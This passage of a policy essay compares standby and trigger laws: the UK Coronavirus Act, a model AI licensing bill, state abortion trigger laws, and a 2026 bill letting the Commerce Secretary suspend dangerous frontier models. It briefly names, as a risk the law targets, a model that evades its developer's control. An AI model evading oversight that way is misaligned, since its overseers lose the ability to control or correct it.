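Several parts of the Coronavirus Act were themselves standby law. Emergency registration of health workers took effect on Royal Assent, but the provisions on volunteers, mental health and food supply needed a minister to bring them into force. The food provisions let the government demand information from suppliers and retailers. The first official report on the Act, in May 2020, said ministers would activate them only if supplies were disrupted and companies refused to share the information voluntarily. A licensing law could similarly leave cooperation with AI model testing voluntary until a developer refused.

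By September 2021 the government had promised to repeal the unused power over gatherings and premises, together with the powers to detain and test people who might be infected. Other provisions had already expired automatically, including one that let the Home Secretary keep fingerprints and DNA profiles for longer and one that relaxed judicial oversight of some national security work. The Act included these two because the government expected judges and officials to fall ill. A longer debate might have questioned them, since they had little to do with stopping a virus.

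### Safeguards on one Act, restrictions under another

The government planned the two-year expiry date from the start. It then amended the bill in the Commons to add a vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions. Ministers also had to report every two months on how they were using the Act and arrange a debate in both Houses after a year.

The six-monthly vote covered the Act's temporary provisions together, so a member who disliked the detention powers could reject them only by also voting against help for hospitals. The Commons committee report *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* suggested criteria for judging the Act and subjects for members to consider, including detention powers and elections. Ministers had to arrange the vote only "as far as practicable", and the powers continued if Parliament was not sitting. If members voted against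 renewal, the government had 21 days to end the provisions, but the Commons never ended the Act this way.

The sunset clause worked better, but some provisions on health staff and indemnity had no two-year limit, and ministers could extend others for up to six months. The Department of Health and Social Care was still issuing its regular reports four months after the main expiry date (*Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions*, 2022).

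The Institute for Government pointed out that a successful vote against the Coronavirus Act would not have lifted a lockdown in England, because ministers imposed lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had attached its new safeguards to the Coronavirus Act. Between January 27, 2020 and March 3, 2022, ministers made 100 sets of domestic health regulations under the 1984 Act by the urgent procedure and one by the ordinary procedure, which requires Parliament's prior approval. They made another 90 sets on international travel, including the hotel quarantine rules, under a procedure that let regulations stand unless Parliament rejected them.

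In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the public inquiry she chaired, Hallett (2025) wrote that decisions were made under secondary legislation "without the benefit of parliamentary scrutiny". That is slightly too strong, since the urgent regulations did need Parliament's approval afterwards. But members have little chance to change a rule when they vote on it weeks after it has taken effect.

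The commission wanted ministers to use the urgent procedure only while a formal declaration of an urgent health situation was in force. Parliament would have to approve regulations within 14 days instead of 28, and they would expire after two months. Scotland had already partly done this in 2022. When it made its temporary powers permanent, it required a public health declaration, normally approved by the Scottish Parliament, before ministers could make most domestic health regulations. It also required ministers to review restrictions every 21 days. Ministers in England can still use the equivalent power without a declaration.

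### Drafting for the last emergency

The commission also asked whether anyone can write such laws in advance. Norway had tried with its Infection Control Act of 1994, but the drafters were responding to HIV and AIDS, so they had not imagined national limits on movement or provided enough safeguards for them. All ten foreign countries the commission studied had to amend or add to their existing laws during the pandemic. Even so, the legislative drafters and public health specialists it consulted preferred to have a framework ready. A former head of the government's legal service told the commission that many of the measures a health emergency might require are fairly standard.

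Legislators writing AI law cannot rely on such a familiar list. Governments have closed schools and quarantined travelers many times, but they have little experience of refusing to license a frontier model, and the models change faster than viruses do. That favors a skeleton bill, but such a bill would give ministers the wide discretion that caused so much trouble in 2020.

The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers thinks the government should publish any legislation it drafts in advance. The government did not publish the flu bill, so Parliament could not study its changes to mental health law and social care in 2019, when there was time. Publication would also have given opponents more time to organize, as the planners of 1939 had feared.

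## A complete AI licensing bill written in advance: the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, posted its draft law for licensing advanced AI online in March 2024, whereas British officials had kept their flu bill private. The group hoped that congressional offices would use some or all of the text, according to its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). When it announced the bill to the press on April 9, no member of Congress had sponsored it.

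The draft covers most of what a licensing regime needs in law. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists permits, a new federal office, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill section by section for his AI newsletter, supporting its aims but objecting to many details.

The Center for AI Policy wanted a permit system that could stop AI development as well as approve it. In an early description of its work, the group wrote that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that its proposals aimed to build the capacity to do so.

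### The agency and its classes of system

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base pay for many posts. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Britain's wartime ministries filled top posts straight from the industries they controlled, which this agency could not do. Mowshowitz wondered whether the rule was too harsh.

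The bill sorts AI systems by how much danger they might pose, using training compute as a rough first measure. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations is "low-concern" and faces no restrictions. A system above that threshold is "medium-concern" unless it meets the test for a higher class. A "high-concern" system has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or is at or very near the frontier of AI development.

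The bill leaves the agency to define "extremely high-concern" systems within 12 months of enactment and to set requirements for deploying them within 30 months. The agency would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer has a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Mowshowitz thought no developer could meet such tests with present methods, so the provision amounts to a ban whose threshold the agency would set later.

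### Four permits

A developer with a high-concern system would need up to four separate permits.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | one particular collection of chips | identity checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against theft |
| Training | one particular system, with the features declared in advance | predicted capabilities and why they are safe, a compute limit and schedule, plans to halt if results depart from the predictions |
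| Model weights | possession of one set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | the final version, for a particular group of users | evidence of alignment, ability to trace use and shut the system down, risks such as bioweapons, hacking and self-replication |

A substantial change to the hardware, the model or the group of users requires a new application. Specialized systems such as self-driving cars, fraud detectors and weather forecasting tools could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill also has a grandfather clause for existing systems.

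The agency would score each application on factors including the developer's plans for insurance and incident reporting, its record in forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. The agency could require outside audits, insurance or limits on computing power. The bill mostly leaves the agency to write the rules on what score an applicant needs.

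### One developer's path through the procedure

A hypothetical company, Northlake, plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations. That is five times the lower threshold, so the model starts as medium-concern, provided it has no dangerous capability and isn't near the frontier. Before training begins, Northlake registers a plan that gives the maximum compute, the model's purpose, its scores on the agency's chosen benchmarks and the training location. Mowshowitz found it strange to ask for the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet.

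Northlake then has to test the model every month. In the third month, the model scores 82 percent on one of the benchmarks the bill uses to identify high-concern systems. The limit is 80 percent, so the company must report the result and stop training.

Northlake now applies for hardware, training and weights permits. A panel of three "AI Judges", human officials drawn at random, reviews each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel has 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. If the agency handles all three applications together and meets its deadline, Northlake can restart training within 60 days. It also needs a deployment permit for the finished model, which can take another 60 days. Northlake could therefore wait 120 days for decisions, or 240 if the agency took the four applications one after another. The bill allows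 for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to decide in time.

If the panel refuses deployment, Northlake can go to an appeals board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. If it gets permission to serve a group of researchers and later wants to sell to the public, it has to apply again.

Under the act, training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony that carries 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit is only a misdemeanor that carries six months to a year. A developer might conclude that it is safer not to apply, an incentive Mowshowitz disliked.

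Northlake would also submit its first application to an agency that has no scoring rules, judges or evaluators until someone supplies them. If the company already needed a permit by then, its training would stay halted.

### Hardware, liability and emergency powers

The agency would also track high-performance AI chips. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the required form would commit a crime.

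Under the bill's civil liability rules, developers have a duty of care and are strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. The bill makes an exception for genuine error. Private parties and public authorities could both sue, several developers could each be liable for the whole loss, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Mowshowitz favors liability in principle but suspects that this version goes too far.

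The bill's emergency powers would be separate from its permit system. The President could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and would need Congress's approval to extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. According to Chilson, guards could also remove people from buildings, and the administrator could destroy hardware and software.

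The administrator could also act without the President, though the two sides disagree about how long. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Either period is much longer than the 72 hours in ARI's proposal. Mowshowitz defended this kind of power, arguing that a president facing a real AI emergency would act anyway and that it is better to have the authority written down.

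### What critics made of the draft

Chilson called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism". He objected that the agency would be funded partly by the fines it imposed, which would give it a reason to impose them. He also pointed to a "one-way ratchet" that would let the administrator update the rules but make it hard to loosen them. Mowshowitz, a supporter, noticed something similar in the yearly review of thresholds, which requires the administrator to correct inadequate thresholds but has no provision for ones that have become unnecessary.

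Green-Lowe also responded in his letter to some of Chilson's other points. He said that the bill exempts harmless systems such as weather forecasting models. On Mowshowitz's reading, their developers would still have to apply, though the short form is a light burden. Chilson had also objected that open-source projects would have to identify and track all their users. Green-Lowe replied that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. That doesn't settle whether they could get a permit, because once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot trace their use, prevent changes or shut the model down. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model would fail five of the eight original deployment criteria. The bill forbids regulators from automatically refusing open-source systems, but he saw no way that a high-concern one could pass, and thought the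 drafters should admit it.

Mowshowitz worried most about officials' discretion. If reputation counts toward a permit, a developer can follow every published rule and still be refused because officials distrust or dislike it. He imagined a government using the reputation clause to deny Elon Musk a permit. But he accepted the case for letting officials use judgment, since a determined company could work around any fixed list of requirements. As a remedy, he preferred turning more of the scoring criteria into firm rules.

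He also thought the appeals process guarded against the wrong mistake. It gives a developer several chances to overturn a refusal, as a criminal court would give a defendant, although the bill's main purpose is to avoid approving a dangerous model by mistake. Jules Robins, the only other person who answered Mowshowitz's public request to read the bill, was less troubled by this because a second senior official would have legal standing to challenge an administrator who was too lax, but worried that the whole scheme depended on top officials who believed in its purpose.

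The most useful criticism for a government in a hurry came from an acquaintance of Mowshowitz's who works on political causes outside AI. The acquaintance found the bill very professionally drafted but considered creating a new agency a serious mistake, because an existing agency given the same powers could start work and enforce the rules sooner after enactment. Mowshowitz left the question open, since a new agency might attract better people and move faster once it existed.

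### Testing the text against lawsuits before enactment

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before it happens, and American courts are very suspicious of such rules. If he is right, a bill written in advance could pass in a week, but a judge could then suspend it for months.

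Lawyers can study that danger in advance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely legal challenges to approval regulation, its term for licensing the training and release of models. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier development, so he has reason to hope such laws would survive. Even so, the paper's conclusions are less encouraging for drafters than one might expect from advocates.

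Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. One of the main cases they rely on is *Bernstein*, from the 1990s, about an encryption program whose author needed a government license to publish it. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine, and the case is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive even if models count as speech, because its procedures would protect applicants. Secrecy rules for AI research would face a much stricter test, which would require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

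Northlake's case shows how the 2024 bill might fare in court. The 60-day limit, the appeals board and access to the courts would help, since courts are more tolerant of a permit system when officials must decide promptly and a judge can review a refusal. Scoring applicants on "reputation" would hurt, because the term is vague and Mark and Scher think that whether courts uphold the rules will depend on how specific they are. Replacing it with a list of past violations that count against an applicant would sacrifice some flexibility but give a judge something to check.

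The drafters clearly wrote Section 6 with the major questions doctrine in mind. Under that doctrine, the Supreme Court refuses to read broad powers into a statute unless Congress plainly granted them. The section declares that Congress intends to delegate authority over the major security risks of advanced AI, and it authorizes the agency to make policy judgments about safety measures. Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress must pass a new law to give an agency this authority, so the clause addresses a real weakness in advance.

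In June 2024, less than three months after the Center announced its bill, the Supreme Court ended the long-standing practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Because the bill leaves so much to an agency's judgment, it needs to be reread with that ruling in mind. The clause most vulnerable to challenge may be the one that forbids courts to set aside a stricter rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so is safe or that the administrator exceeded his authority. Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at it.

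Mark and Scher consider slow agency rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval regulation. Major federal rules normally take effect only after 60 days, so that Congress can review them. The bill would let the administrator skip the wait when delay would create a major security risk, though Congress could still strike the rule down. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue a similar one as long as it changed a material threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the section against Chilson, agreed with him about this last provision and wanted it removed.

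They also advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Suppose Northlake gets its training permit, spends heavily on training and then cannot get permission to deploy. It will argue that the first permit gave it a reasonable expectation of the second. One sentence in the statute could rule out that argument, and lawmakers can agree on it more easily before any company has money at stake.

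This vetting cannot make it certain that the bill would survive a legal challenge, because federal courts do not rule on bills that Congress has not passed. Until then, a drafter can only get opinions from hostile lawyers and reduce the number of provisions that are easy to challenge.

### Which parts have aged

The compute threshold was low even in 2024. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* notes that no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 operations by April of that year, so the medium-concern class began at about a fiftieth of the largest known training run. Lawmakers have since set higher thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

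If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^24 operations cost roughly $1.4 million, which many companies and universities can afford. If Congress enacted the 2024 text unchanged, the agency would receive training plans and monthly test results from all of them while it was still hiring staff.

An updater would also have to say which operations count as part of the "final training run," because developers now put much of their effort into further training after the main run, and they can make a capable small model by training it on the outputs of a large one. The benchmark trigger goes out of date even faster, because a score of 80 percent on a test from early 2024 may no longer distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Robins saw two more gaps. Developers might train a frontier model on scattered computers without gathering a stock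 of specialized chips, and a model built for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, might acquire broad abilities during training.

If the grandfather clause exempts all models that exist on the day of enactment, each year of delay adds another generation of models to the exempt group, including some that the drafters would have wanted the agency to examine.

Small errors also go uncorrected in a bill that nobody is using. Section 6 refers to the emergency powers in Section 11, but those powers are in Section 16, and Section 11 deals with appeals. The reference is probably left over from an earlier numbering. A careful editor with enough time would catch the error, but a legislature passing the bill in one evening might miss it.

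In April 2025 the Center's staff released a successor bill, the Responsible AI Act, which exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Under the new version, independent auditors would examine a system before a federal office reviewed the audit and issued a deployment permit. The bill also provided compensation for innocent parties whom the government harmed in an emergency. Within 13 months, the drafters had changed both whom the law covered and who did the testing. The new threshold will also become outdated, because a billion dollars buys more computing power each year.

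### Two drafts that age differently

A group of Chinese scholars led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has written a model AI law under which the government would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services. Developers would need a permit for anything on the list and would only have to register the rest. The list is separate from the statute, so officials could update it without amending the law, which makes the text easy to keep ready. But developers could learn very little from the statute about whether they would need a permit, and an American court might find that much delegation to officials hard to accept.

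Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a federal statute that would require large developers to publish how they manage risks. It would not license models or give the government any power to block a release. An outdated definition would do less damage in this statute than in a licensing law, because a company covered by mistake would have to publish a document but could still release its product. The statute would also give a later licensing office some information about the companies it had to regulate.

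### Who keeps a shelf bill up to date

No office appears to have introduced either version of the Center's bill as a whole. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) acknowledges that the text was ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing and invites offices to use any part of it without credit, which makes the bill's influence hard to trace. The group's fundraising page, *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, reports that congressional offices accepted some of the group's line edits to other AI bills, but describes drafting and publishing the model law as its biggest accomplishment. The group also endorsed Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers a subject in the 2024 draft, though there is no sign that Grassley's text came from that draft.

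With the 2025 version of the bill, the Center published an executive summary, a section-by-section explainer, a policy brief and an estimate of the regime's cost. A congressional office would need most of these papers to defend the bill in committee, and someone would have to revise them every time the bill changed.

By then the group was running out of money. Green-Lowe asked donors for help within 30 days and warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. In June 2025, about two months after releasing the new bill, the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It estimated that restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. No one in Congress had taken up the bill, and its upkeep depended on donors, unlike Britain's wartime drafts, which salaried civil servants had kept up to date.

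The Center for AI Policy still offers to review draft legislation confidentially for congressional offices, so an office that took up the 2025 text could at least ask the group what a clause was for.

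## Laws that wait for an event: the state abortion trigger laws

The Center for AI Policy's bill would still need a sponsor and a majority when a crisis came. A law with a trigger avoids that delay because the legislature has already passed it. American abortion law provides the best-documented recent test of such laws. The Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) that the Constitution protected a right to abortion, and in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) reaffirmed that right for the months before a fetus can survive outside the womb. Thirteen states enacted bans that would take effect if the Court overturned these rulings, which it did on June 24, 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Some of the bans took effect immediately, including one that South Dakota had passed 17 years earlier.

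### Why a law can depend on a later event

The legal basis for such laws goes back to a dispute over import duties. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the United States free of duty. If the President found that a country exporting them was charging unfair duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties Congress had already set would apply. Marshall Field & Co. and other importers, seeking refunds of duties they had paid on cloth and lace, argued that Congress had unlawfully given the President its power to make law.

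In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress had made the law itself when it decided that the suspension would take effect "upon a named contingency". The President was a "mere agent" who determined whether the event had happened and declared it. He could not choose the duties, and once he found that the event had happened, he had to act. He had discretion only over how long the suspension lasted. Two justices dissented on this point.

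The Court relied on a century of similar statutes, some much looser. A 1794 law let the President stop all shipping in American ports "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". An 1866 law came closer to licensing because it depended on a judgment about safety. It banned imports of cattle and hides from every foreign country, but the Treasury Secretary could lift the ban for any country whose exports he found unlikely to spread disease.

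*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) concerned a less mechanical task. Congress had authorized the President to adjust import duties to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs, so he had to work out a rate as well as report a fact. According to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, the Court formally relied on the same theory of contingency. But it added that Congress must "lay down by legislative act an intelligible principle" for the official to follow, as Chief Justice Taft put it, quoted in Ballotpedia's *J.W. Hampton Jr. & Co. v. United States*.

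This test is lenient. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the U.S. Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In the case it discusses, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine justices upheld a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, for which a federal agency sets the charges. They accepted that the agency could support an "evolving level" of service as technology changed, because Congress had fixed the criteria. That should help a drafter who wants to let an AI agency update a computing threshold.

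But the more power an agency receives, the less discretion the Court will accept. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, said Congress must give far more detailed instructions if it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry, and AI licensing might well count as regulating one. If Congress passed a skeleton bill and also let an official decide when to activate it, the official would control both the timing and the content. A court might still uphold the law, but it would be easier to defend if Congress wrote the main rules itself and only the law's start depended on a later event.

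### Thirteen laws waiting for one ruling

Most of the 13 states passed their trigger laws once Roe v. Wade looked likely to be overturned. After President Trump had nominated Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh to the Court, PBS's *What are trigger laws?* counted only five states with such laws, and most of those laws were over ten years old. Route Fifty's *‘Trigger Laws’ in Some States Would Ban Abortion Immediately* counted ten states in December 2020, after Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation.

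The legislators who passed abortion trigger laws already knew what they wanted and were waiting only for the Constitution to allow it. A legislature that passed an AI trigger law would more likely be unsure whether licensing was necessary, so its members would have to agree in advance on what evidence would convince them. That may be harder than agreeing to wait for a court ruling.

In 2018 Mississippi banned most abortions after 15 weeks, without making the ban depend on a change in the case law. A clinic and one of its doctors sued on the day the bill was signed, and a federal district court blocked the law. The case became *Dobbs*, which the state won four years later, and the delay came entirely from the courts. A trigger law mostly postpones such a legal challenge until the event, although opponents of a 1975 Illinois trigger provision did challenge it in federal court before then. Federal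 judges held in 1978 and 1980 that the provision did not express an unlawful purpose.

*The Problem with Dobbs and the Rule of Legality* (Aceves, 2022) argues that the trigger laws were invalid because they let the Supreme Court complete the definition of a crime, which only a legislature may do. *Field* suggests an answer to this objection, since legislators in Louisiana, for example, had defined the prohibited acts themselves and the Court's ruling only removed an obstacle. But *Field* concerned Congress, and state constitutions have their own rules on delegation.

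Aceves also argued that a law that is unconstitutional when it passes is void from the start, so a later ruling cannot revive it. Other scholars reply that courts can only refuse to enforce a statute, not erase it. This dispute matters less for AI, because evidence of danger would trigger a licensing act, and the act could be constitutional when Congress passed it.

### What happened after the ruling

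Some state trigger laws took effect automatically, and others did so after a fixed number of days. In *What Triggers the ‘Trigger Laws’ That Could Ban Abortions?*, Cahn found the 13 states almost evenly split between two approaches, one of which required an official to certify that the event had happened. The table shows two automatic laws and two with a waiting period.

| State | Year enacted | Years before *Dobbs* | Waiting period | Earliest start |
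|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2005 | about 17 | none | June 24, 2022 |
| Louisiana | 2006 | about 16 | none | June 24, 2022 |
| Tennessee | 2019 | about 3 | 30 days | July 24, 2022 |
| Idaho | 2020 | about 2 | 30 days | July 24, 2022 |

The bans in South Dakota, Louisiana and Kentucky took effect immediately, according to the news site The 19th (2022). The July date for Tennessee and Idaho assumes that the 30 days ran from the ruling itself. A waiting period can start later if the statute refers to the Court's formal judgment. Aceves explains that the Court normally issues its mandate 25 days after judgment in a case from a state court. In a case from a federal court, such as *Dobbs*, the Court usually issues no formal mandate, and the clerk sends the lower court a certified copy of the judgment. A 30-day clause tied to the mandate in a state case would therefore delay a law by at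 least 55 days. A drafter can avoid the uncertainty by naming the document that starts the waiting period.

Sources disagreed even about which states belonged in the automatic group. Aceves included Missouri and Utah, but The 19th named only the three states above and reported that other laws had further conditions to meet. It also noted little precedent for how such laws should take effect. By July, opponents were challenging some of the laws in court, where a judge could suspend a ban already in effect. The drafters, who had chosen the 30 days, could not control how long a lawsuit took.

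A waiting period also gives people notice before something they do becomes a crime. The Eighteenth Amendment, which prohibited the manufacture and sale of alcohol, took effect one year after it was ratified.

A licensing law could also use the wait to set up the agency that would issue licenses. States didn't need a new office to enforce abortion bans, because the police and courts already existed. If an AI licensing requirement took effect as abruptly, it would in effect pause any work that needed a license until the agency was ready. Congress could avoid this with two triggers. An early warning, such as a model reaching a certain level of capability, would release money for hiring and rule-writing, and a more serious finding would bring the licensing requirement into force. Britain's War Book used a similar sequence, with a precautionary stage before the fighting.

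### Who declares that the event has happened

A Supreme Court ruling is an unusually good trigger because it is public, dated and issued by a single body. But its meaning can still be unclear. Louisiana's ban was to take effect after any decision that reversed *Roe* "in whole or in part" and thereby restored the state's authority to prohibit abortion, or after a constitutional amendment with the same effect.

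In *Dobbs*, six justices voted to uphold Mississippi's 15-week limit on abortion, but one of them, Chief Justice Roberts, did not want to overturn *Roe* and *Casey*. If one of the other five had agreed with him, the Court might have upheld the limit without overruling either case. Louisiana could then have claimed that the Court had reversed *Roe* in part, and its opponents could have answered that the state still had no authority to ban abortion outright.

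The arrival of dangerous AI would be a much vaguer event than a court ruling, so a licensing law would probably need an official to certify that it had happened. Certification sets a definite date, but it can come late. In 1815 Congress agreed to repeal certain duties for any country that stopped discriminating against American trade. The city of Bremen had ended its discrimination by May of that year, but President Monroe did not proclaim the repeal until July 1818, after receiving proof.

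An official can also be wrong. Starting in March 1884, President Arthur suspended extra duties on goods from Cuba and Puerto Rico, on the condition that American products received equal treatment there. President Cleveland revoked the suspension 31 months later, in October 1886, because the islands' ports were still charging discriminatory duties on some American goods.

A licensing law should therefore settle in advance whether a court can review the certificate and whether the licensing duty continues during the review. If a lawsuit automatically suspends the duty, the first developer to sue can halt licensing for everyone. If nobody can challenge the certificate, an official could activate the law on weak evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the duty in force while a court reviews the evidence by a fixed deadline. The statute should also say what happens if the evidence is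 strong but the official refuses to issue the certificate.

Private testing organizations could supply the evidence, but giving them the final decision would be legally risky. American courts distinguish private bodies that advise an agency from those that govern in its place. The telephone fund upheld in 2025 shows how an agency can keep control without much delay. A private company prepares the figures, and the agency reviews them and publishes the resulting charge. The agency then has 14 days to make changes before the charge counts as approved. An AI trigger could work similarly, with a test result taking effect unless the agency rejects it within a set time. Officials could not then stop the process simply by failing to act.

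### Old text and newer laws

A trigger law takes effect alongside any older laws the legislature has not repealed and any it passed after enacting the trigger law. Nine states still had unrepealed abortion bans from before 1973. Four of them, Arkansas, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Texas, had also passed trigger laws, and Mississippi also had its 15-week law. If the older bans became enforceable again, as some scholars believe, doctors in Mississippi would have had to work out how three statutes applied together.

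A drafter can reduce this problem with a clause specifying which law prevails, but a clause written in 2006 can't name a statute from 2018. Someone has to compare the texts again whenever the legislature passes a related law. Louisiana's code also now contains the 2006 Act under a different section number, so readers who follow an older citation may end up in the wrong place.

The technology that a standby law regulates can also change before the law takes effect. The New Republic observed before *Dobbs* that the legislators who wrote the trigger laws had not fully anticipated the future of reproductive medicine, and predicted that the laws would probably not be the final word. AI changes faster than medicine. If a licensing law passed in 2026 were activated in 2036, regulators might have to deal with kinds of systems that its definitions did not cover, and with ten years of state and federal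 rules on the same companies.

### A past majority and a later public

Aceves's most serious objection is that the public may no longer support a trigger law when it takes effect. Louisiana's Act dates from 2006, so in 2022 it bound people who had been too young to vote for the legislators who passed it, or had not yet been born. He cites the scholars William Treanor and Gene Sperling, who would require the support of a current majority before enforcing such revived laws when they restrict individual liberties. The objection is strongest for the older laws, but at least eight of the 13 states passed theirs after Kavanaugh's nomination in 2018, only a few years before the ruling.

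A later legislature can repeal a dormant law, as Illinois did in 2017 with its 1975 trigger law, five years before it could have taken effect. But repeal requires a majority to act on a subject that may not seem urgent, while supporters can keep the law by doing nothing. Repeal is even harder in Congress, where a President who favors the law can veto the repeal and a little over a third of one chamber can sustain the veto.

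Congress could make an AI trigger expire every few years unless members voted to renew it. The law would then have recent support whenever the event came, and members could update its definitions at each renewal. But each renewal would also give opponents a chance to let the law lapse, and if they succeeded shortly before a crisis, the government would have to wait for Congress to pass a new bill.

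## Emergency orders and triggers in the federal AI bills of 2025 and 2026

The triggers in the leading AI bills in Congress are narrower than those in the abortion trigger laws, which took effect after one court ruling and banned a whole practice. Most of these bills would let the government stop a particular developer's model after an official or a judge finds a certain danger, or after a certain kind of incident. The government could use such a power in the months between the passage of a licensing law and the first licensing decisions.

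The most detailed version is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) put forward in July 2026. Congress would write the rule and an official would decide whether the facts fit it, as in the contingent legislation that the Supreme Court upheld in *Field v. Clark*, but here the official would also choose the remedy.

### What the Secretary of Commerce has to find

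Under the July text of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers only harm that arises in one of three ways. The model might give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

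The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself need not be close. A model that can help someone build a pathogen arguably presents that risk from the day anyone can use it, even if an attack is years away. On this reading, the Secretary could act early. A developer would reply that this leaves almost no meaning in the word "imminent", which suggests that the disaster must be close, and a court might agree. The drafters could settle the matter by adding a sentence to specify how near the harm itself must be.

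The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, its staff must first apply them to the case and attach the result. Section 8 doesn't require the department to publish methods, however, and without them this step doesn't apply. That would help a Secretary who had to act in the first months, but developers would have little idea what evidence could count against them.

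An order can apply only to certain users, purposes or channels of access, and it can depend on whether specified safeguards are present. An order that forbids deployment without a particular safeguard works much like a license condition for that one model. The Secretary couldn't impose such a condition on the whole industry with a single order, because each order has to name a developer and a model and describe the danger. But few companies train frontier models, so a determined Secretary could get close to a temporary licensing system with a handful of orders.

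The order also covers altered versions of the model, such as fine-tuned, compressed or merged copies, and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and helps them get around it. Each day of violation can cost $10 million, and a willful violation is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

### Up to 45 days without a judge

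The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the danger exists, before completing the finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance afterward.

Suppose the department serves a provisional order on Northlake, the hypothetical developer that applied for permits under the 2024 bill. The table shows the slowest path the FRONTIER Act allows.

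| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The department serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Northlake's last day to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if Northlake asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
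| 55 | If Northlake sues on day 45, last day for the court to set a schedule |
| 135 | A final order dating from day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Northlake can shorten the process by asking for a hearing on the day it receives the order. The Secretary then has until day 30 to decide, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, on day 37 at the latest. At the hearing, the department must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary, who issues the order, may also choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

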